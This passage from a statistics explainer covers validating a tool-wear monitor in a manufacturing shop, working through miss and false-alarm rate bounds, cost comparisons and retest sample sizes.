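
The shop should also run the final test only once. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of catching 59 broken tools in a row, but a supplier who runs the test ten times has a 39% chance of getting at least one perfect score.

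Suppose the monitor catches 57 of 59 broken tools and raises false alarms on 12 of 600 good ones. The observed miss rate is 3.4%, with an upper bound of 10.3%, and the observed false alarm rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.2%. By the pump shop's cost formula, using the monitor over 20,000 operations, 300 of them with a broken tool, would cost about €14,700 at the observed rates and €21,100 at the upper bounds. Never stopping costs €30,000, so the monitor is cheaper in both cases and the shop does not need a larger test to decide.

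For the engine part, cost alone leads to the same conclusion. At the upper bounds, the monitor would cost about €1.7 million, compared with €4 million for checking every tool. If the shop instead caps the miss rate at 0.1% because a miss could kill someone, it needs to test the monitor on 2,995 broken tools, as shown in the first table.

A retest after a small change can be smaller than the first test. Ten dull or broken tools are enough to reveal a severe decline, since a monitor that now misses half of such tools would catch all ten only about once in a thousand tries. Ten are too few to reliably reveal a modest decline, because a monitor that now misses one in ten would still catch all ten 35% of the time.
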